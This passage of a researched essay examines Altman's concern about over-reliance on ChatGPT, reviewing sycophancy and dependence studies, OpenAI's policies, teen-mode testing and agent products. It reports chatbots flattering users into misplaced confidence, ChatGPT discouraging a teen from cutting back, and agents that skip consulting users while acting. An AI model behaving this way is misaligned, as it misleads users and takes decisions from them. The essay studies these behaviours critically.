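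"Dependence" in the title refers to participants' trust in the AI and how likely they said they were to use it again. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether participants did use it again, or whether they found it harder to decide without it. Saying they would use it again does not by itself show dependence, since people also say they would return to a good doctor or a restaurant they like.

The comparison also makes it hard to separate the effects of flattery and criticism, because the second chatbot was critical rather than neutral. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that took no side. In their experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made participants no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict and no less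 able to see that person's perspective. The Stanford study used different measures, but these results give some reason to think that part of the effect it found came from the critical chatbot making people more contrite.

In the UK trial, GPT-4o's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. When the researchers analyzed the components of sycophancy separately, flattery and validation-seeking were associated with people following advice more often. That finding is tentative because they ran the analysis after seeing the main result and had not varied flattery at random. Participants were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only wanted to hear their own views repeated.

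The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A flattering chatbot may mostly approve of what people already intend to do, which would make them surer of themselves, as in the Stanford experiments, without leading them to take more of its suggestions. That would differ from the problem Altman described, because these people would still be making their own decisions, but with less pushback.

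### Weeks of use

One conversation can't show how a habit develops. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice.

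The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. The researchers measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Voice users scored about 0.1 lower than text users. People assigned personal topics scored 0.06 lower than those who could choose their own, though they were also very slightly lonelier. These comparisons adjust for time spent with ChatGPT, which varied between the groups, so they are slightly weaker evidence of cause and effect than unadjusted comparisons would be.

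The trial's more worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after adjustment for their starting levels. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have isolated them, or a bad month may have made them both lonelier and more inclined to chat. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what four weeks without it would have done.

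Kirk and colleagues found clearer signs of attachment in their four-week trial, which randomly varied the chatbot's friendliness. The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging at first on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Yet people who used them became sadder about conversations ending and more interested in having an AI companion. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a friendly chatbot instead of a distant one, one more will develop this pattern. Friendliness brought no lasting benefit to emotional or social health.

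Talking with a chatbot about emotional and personal matters instead of politics raised a measure of reliance by about 9 points, and the gap grew over the month. The measure included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, which is fairly close to the habit Altman described. But some of the difference was inevitable, because a debate about government policy gives people little advice to act on.

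The 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues included a three-week trial of flattery with 1,364 American adults. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, often about doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral version. Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people.

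They also expressed stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. They were drawn to it mainly because they felt it understood them, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of past conversations. In a separate test, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic version over the other two, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful. A company that relied on such choices to design its chatbot would end up choosing the sycophantic version.

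The effects in the three-week trial were small, and an ordinary chatbot would probably produce smaller ones, since the researchers had removed affirming language from the neutral version. The trial is still the best evidence so far that flattery can lead people to seek advice more from a chatbot and less from their friends.

None of these trials found people losing the ability to decide for themselves, but none really tested for it. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that in short tasks, people who received AI advice gained more confidence in themselves than people who did not. That is the opposite of the anxiety Altman describes in young users, though confidence just after getting help is weak evidence of how people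 feel without it. The trials also weren't designed around young adults, and the average age in the OpenAI and MIT trial was 40.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that all of them, on average, agreed with and flattered participants. This tendency has increased only slightly since 2024, and the increase could be due to chance. In the same study's experiment on people's choices, even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic than every model in the comparison did not push those choices towards extremes.

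A company's newer models can also be more sycophantic than its older ones. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

Rankings of models by sycophancy depend heavily on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two tests that ranked the same models in opposite order. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of whether models give in to users' factual claims, and the least on a test of whether they protect users' self-image when giving advice. The advice test is clearly more relevant to someone asking whether to leave a partner.

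Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026).

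## What OpenAI and Altman did after the remark

At the Federal Reserve, Altman said that OpenAI was studying over-reliance and trying to understand what to do about it. Thirteen days later, on 4 August 2025, the company announced in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that ChatGPT should respond to personal challenges by "guiding—not deciding". If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", it should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with them rather than give an answer. OpenAI said this new behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions" would arrive soon.

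PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer' when asked* connected the boyfriend example to Altman's worry about young people. But OpenAI's post doesn't mention the conference, and the company had already listed emotional over-reliance as a safety concern in May, so the work had probably begun before he spoke.

The rule addresses only half of what Altman described. Under it, ChatGPT shouldn't tell young people what to do, but they can still tell it everything. A list of pros and cons can also suggest an answer, since someone who reads six reasons to leave and two to stay will probably take it as advice to leave.

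### Whether chatbots keep to the rule

OpenAI's post gave no figures that outsiders could use to check the rule. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing it by measuring how far 25 language models support users' control over their own lives. In one group of tests, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the reply. A second model marks the response out of ten.

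In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. This suggests that a distressed user who pleads for a verdict is a harder case than a plain question about a boyfriend. Such a user is also more like the people in the Claude records who asked what to do about everything. Across all six behaviours in the benchmark, support for users' agency was low to moderate, and more capable models did not consistently do better.

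Each test was also a single exchange, while the most dependent users have very long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a chatbot that mentions a suicide hotline at first but gives an unsafe answer many messages later. The rule about personal decisions could plausibly weaken in the same way.

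Sturgeon and colleagues had two reasons for wanting models to defer. They assumed that people should not rely on current models for consequential decisions in a brief exchange, which may stop being true as models improve. They also argued that a person who lets a chatbot decide is less fully the source of their own actions, which would remain true however good the advice became.

A chatbot can also hold back too much. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) scored 4,134 replies from 18 models on what remained after deleting every sentence that only reassured, validated or vaguely encouraged the user. In their main example, a frightened person who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful reply tells them to file for unemployment that day and check their options before cancelling health insurance, while a poor one tells them to take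 their time and reach out to friends. On scenarios designed to elicit this mistake, failure rates ranged from zero to 37.7%, and stronger models generally did better.

If someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, telling them only that the choice is theirs is equally unhelpful. OpenAI's rule requires more, because weighing pros and cons means naming them, including a decisive one such as violence. But a model could easily learn to withhold a verdict without learning to help the person decide.

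### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o and other older models in ChatGPT. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* described its tone as "frostier", with less of the banter and flattery that had led many users to become attached, and judged the change broadly responsible.

Many users were furious. The change had disrupted some users' work routines, while others were grieving. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) described another user for whom GPT-4o had filled a void after a best friend's death and a breakup. By Sunday, Altman had said OpenAI would bring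 the model back.

OpenAI was restoring GPT-4o, a model it considered worse than GPT-5 on emotional reliance. On 4 August it had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of "delusion or emotional dependency", and on 26 August it said that GPT-5 had made meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy reliance. The one figure it gave, a drop of more than 25% in poor responses, was for mental health emergencies. The company did have a good reason to relent, because suddenly removing a model that people rely on during a bad period of their lives may hurt them more than letting them keep it for a while.

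The protest is good evidence that some people were strongly attached to a chatbot. We can't tell much from it about how many, because 10,000 upvotes is tiny compared with ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time. It also doesn't show that the protesters couldn't decide things alone, since people can be strongly attached to a chatbot without relying on it to make their decisions.

### Altman's post of 10 August

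Altman responded to the protest with a long post on X explaining when he thinks reliance is good and when it is bad, which he had not done at the Federal Reserve. He called the post his current thinking and "not yet an official" OpenAI position. Kellogg's *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* includes screenshots of almost the whole post.

Altman wrote that many people use ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach, and that this "can be really good". He said OpenAI will be proud if they get good advice, make progress towards their own goals and become more satisfied with life over the years, "even if they use and rely on ChatGPT a lot". He said it is bad if they think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but it is nudging them, without their knowledge, away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it", or if they want to use it less and feel unable to.

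Altman then wrote that he could imagine a future in which many people trust ChatGPT's advice on their most important decisions. "Although that could be great, it makes me uneasy," he wrote. He expected it to happen to some degree anyway, with billions of people soon talking to an AI in this way. He said that society and OpenAI had to make it "a big net positive".

Altman's position in the August post is softer than the one he took in July. By the post's standards, OpenAI should be proud if a 22-year-old asks ChatGPT about every decision, does what it says, flourishes for ten years and could stop at any time. At the Federal Reserve in July, Altman had said that living this way felt bad even if the advice was excellent. The two positions are compatible if the August standards apply to individuals and the July objection applies to a whole society that hands over its decisions. But Altman did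 not make that distinction, and the only trace of the July objection in the August post is the word "uneasy".

The August standards are also hard to apply, because users cannot report that ChatGPT is nudging them off course if they don't notice it. As part of the solution, Altman proposed having ChatGPT talk to users about how they are doing with their short-term and long-term goals. That might identify people who know they are stuck, but it would be much worse at identifying those whom flattery has made wrongly confident, since people in the studies of sycophancy tended to like the chatbot that flattered them.

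### A newborn, a podcast and a business school

Altman said on the American talk show *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon* that he could not imagine "figuring out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT", as quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Tells Jimmy Fallon* (2025). He also noted that parents had managed without chatbots for millennia. *OpenAI CEO Says He "Couldn't Imagine" Raising His Newborn Without ChatGPT* (Garrity, 2025) dates the interview to 8 December 2025, when Altman's son was eight months old. *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the quotation on 4 June 2026 and described Altman as having "recently" become a parent.

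Although Altman sounds here like the young people he had worried about, he was talking about a new and confusing job, and a parent can look up what is normal for a baby without handing over any decision. In the same interview, he said the pace of change worried him and that people needed time to adapt to the technology (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*).

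In July 2026 the host of the podcast *Invest Like the Best* asked Altman what worried him most about AI. Altman named a problem that he thought got little attention: "how are we going to avoid cognitive atrophy?" He said people had to make sure they were "stretching our brains more and more", The Next Web reported. He had made this point more cheerfully around the launch of GPT-5, in an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. Some people would do more with the new tools and some less, he told her, but those who wanted to use ChatGPT to think harder could, according to a transcript by The Singju Post.

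Cognitive atrophy, the weakening of minds from lack of use, is different from the concern Altman raised at the Federal Reserve in July 2025. Individuals can do something about atrophy by choosing to think. At the Federal Reserve, he was partly worried about what happens when a whole society relies on AI, which individuals could not fix through their own effort.

On the podcast, Altman also looked forward to a "pretty magical" personal AI that reads a user's documents, listens to their meetings and tells them what to do next. He also said that people are very good at a kind of judgment that AI "seems to really deeply struggle with". If so, a person who overrules an AI may well improve on its advice, unlike the human partner in his chess story.

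In an interview with Stanford's business school, Altman said his "chronic disappointment with MBA students" is that they always want to do "the thing that was cool five years ago". Several headlines in October 2026 broadened this into a scolding of young people for avoiding AI. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, extended the remark to a whole generation that was failing to embrace AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI*, went further, but also reported that the interviewer got a big laugh by pointing out that AI is itself "the cool thing right now".

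Altman was urging business students to start new kinds of companies, many of which he expected to use OpenAI's technology. This advice doesn't conflict with his warning, because a founder can build such a company and still choose a spouse or a city without asking ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies settings and safeguards to accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI said that in this mode ChatGPT should not "encourage emotional dependence". The mode does not cover the young adults who make up much of the group Altman was describing.

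Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The group rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. The rating is based largely on how ChatGPT handled crises such as suicidal thoughts, so it is not a finding about everyday reliance.

Other parts of the test come closer to Altman's concern. The testers ran 168 prompts about relationships and development on the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were functionally the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT acknowledged the concern and then said, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when a teenager described a problem with another person, but rarely when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment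 to ChatGPT.

The homework tests gave the clearest example of a safeguard that users can ignore. When testers asked ChatGPT to complete an assignment after the launch, it reminded them of a mode that teaches with hints in 91% of runs. It still did the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the launch. Testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each small decision would probably never see one.

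Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version wasn't "acting that differently" from the old one. But among the prompts that experts thought called for crisis help, the share of replies that suggested involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The effect of the teen settings is uncertain because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. Nobody measured how closely the testers agreed in their scoring, and none of the published results covers a teenager asking ChatGPT to make a life decision.

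The testers also left out the settings for style and tone. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. In the British four-week trial, friendlier versions of a chatbot made people sadder about conversations ending, so a teenager who uses those settings may become more attached than the tests suggest.

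### Agents that act for the user

In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice still has to act on it and may reconsider first, but an agent can act without giving them that chance.

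The "guiding—not deciding" rule covers what ChatGPT says about personal decisions. Agents also take actions, so it matters whether they check with the user first. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared how often models judged that they should consult the user about a proposed action with how often they consulted the user while carrying out the task. Every model consulted the user less often while acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Dots may do better or worse. Most of what people give an agent will be errands, which Altman has never objected to delegating, but people can use the same agent to email an estranged parent.

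### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics have accused Altman of warning against his own product. TechRadar's writer found it hard not to see the August post as "preaching from the rafters while benefiting from the chaos". The Next Web compared his worry about over-reliance to a confectioner warning about sugar. Some Reddit users had gone further and taken the Federal Reserve remark for marketing. That suspicion has some logic, since by worrying that people will obey ChatGPT even when its advice is excellent, Altman also suggests that it might be.

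OpenAI responded in a post on 4 August 2025: "Our goal isn't to hold your attention." It said that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also said that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it hopes people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and subscribe long term.

Those statements are consistent with each other, but they don't address the charge, because people can rely heavily on a product that takes little of their attention. Someone who spends two minutes a day asking ChatGPT what to do, and always does it, relies on it completely. By OpenAI's measures she would look like a success, because she gets what she came for, returns every day and pays. A company could sincerely stop chasing attention and still profit from the habit that Altman said felt bad.

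Altman's warning is inconsistent with OpenAI's business, most plainly with the return of GPT-4o and the promotion of agents that do more on a user's behalf. That doesn't make the warning false, and his argument about a society that hands its decisions to one system is as strong or as weak as it would be from anyone else. But his claim that the habit is "really common" rests on his word, so his interests matter there. They could bias him in either direction, because OpenAI gains if ChatGPT seems indispensable and loses if it seems harmful.

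Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. Unlike the critics who call Altman a hypocrite, the states accuse his company of making false claims, which a court can test against evidence. But their case is about OpenAI's safety assurances, so it would not settle whether young people have stopped making their own decisions.
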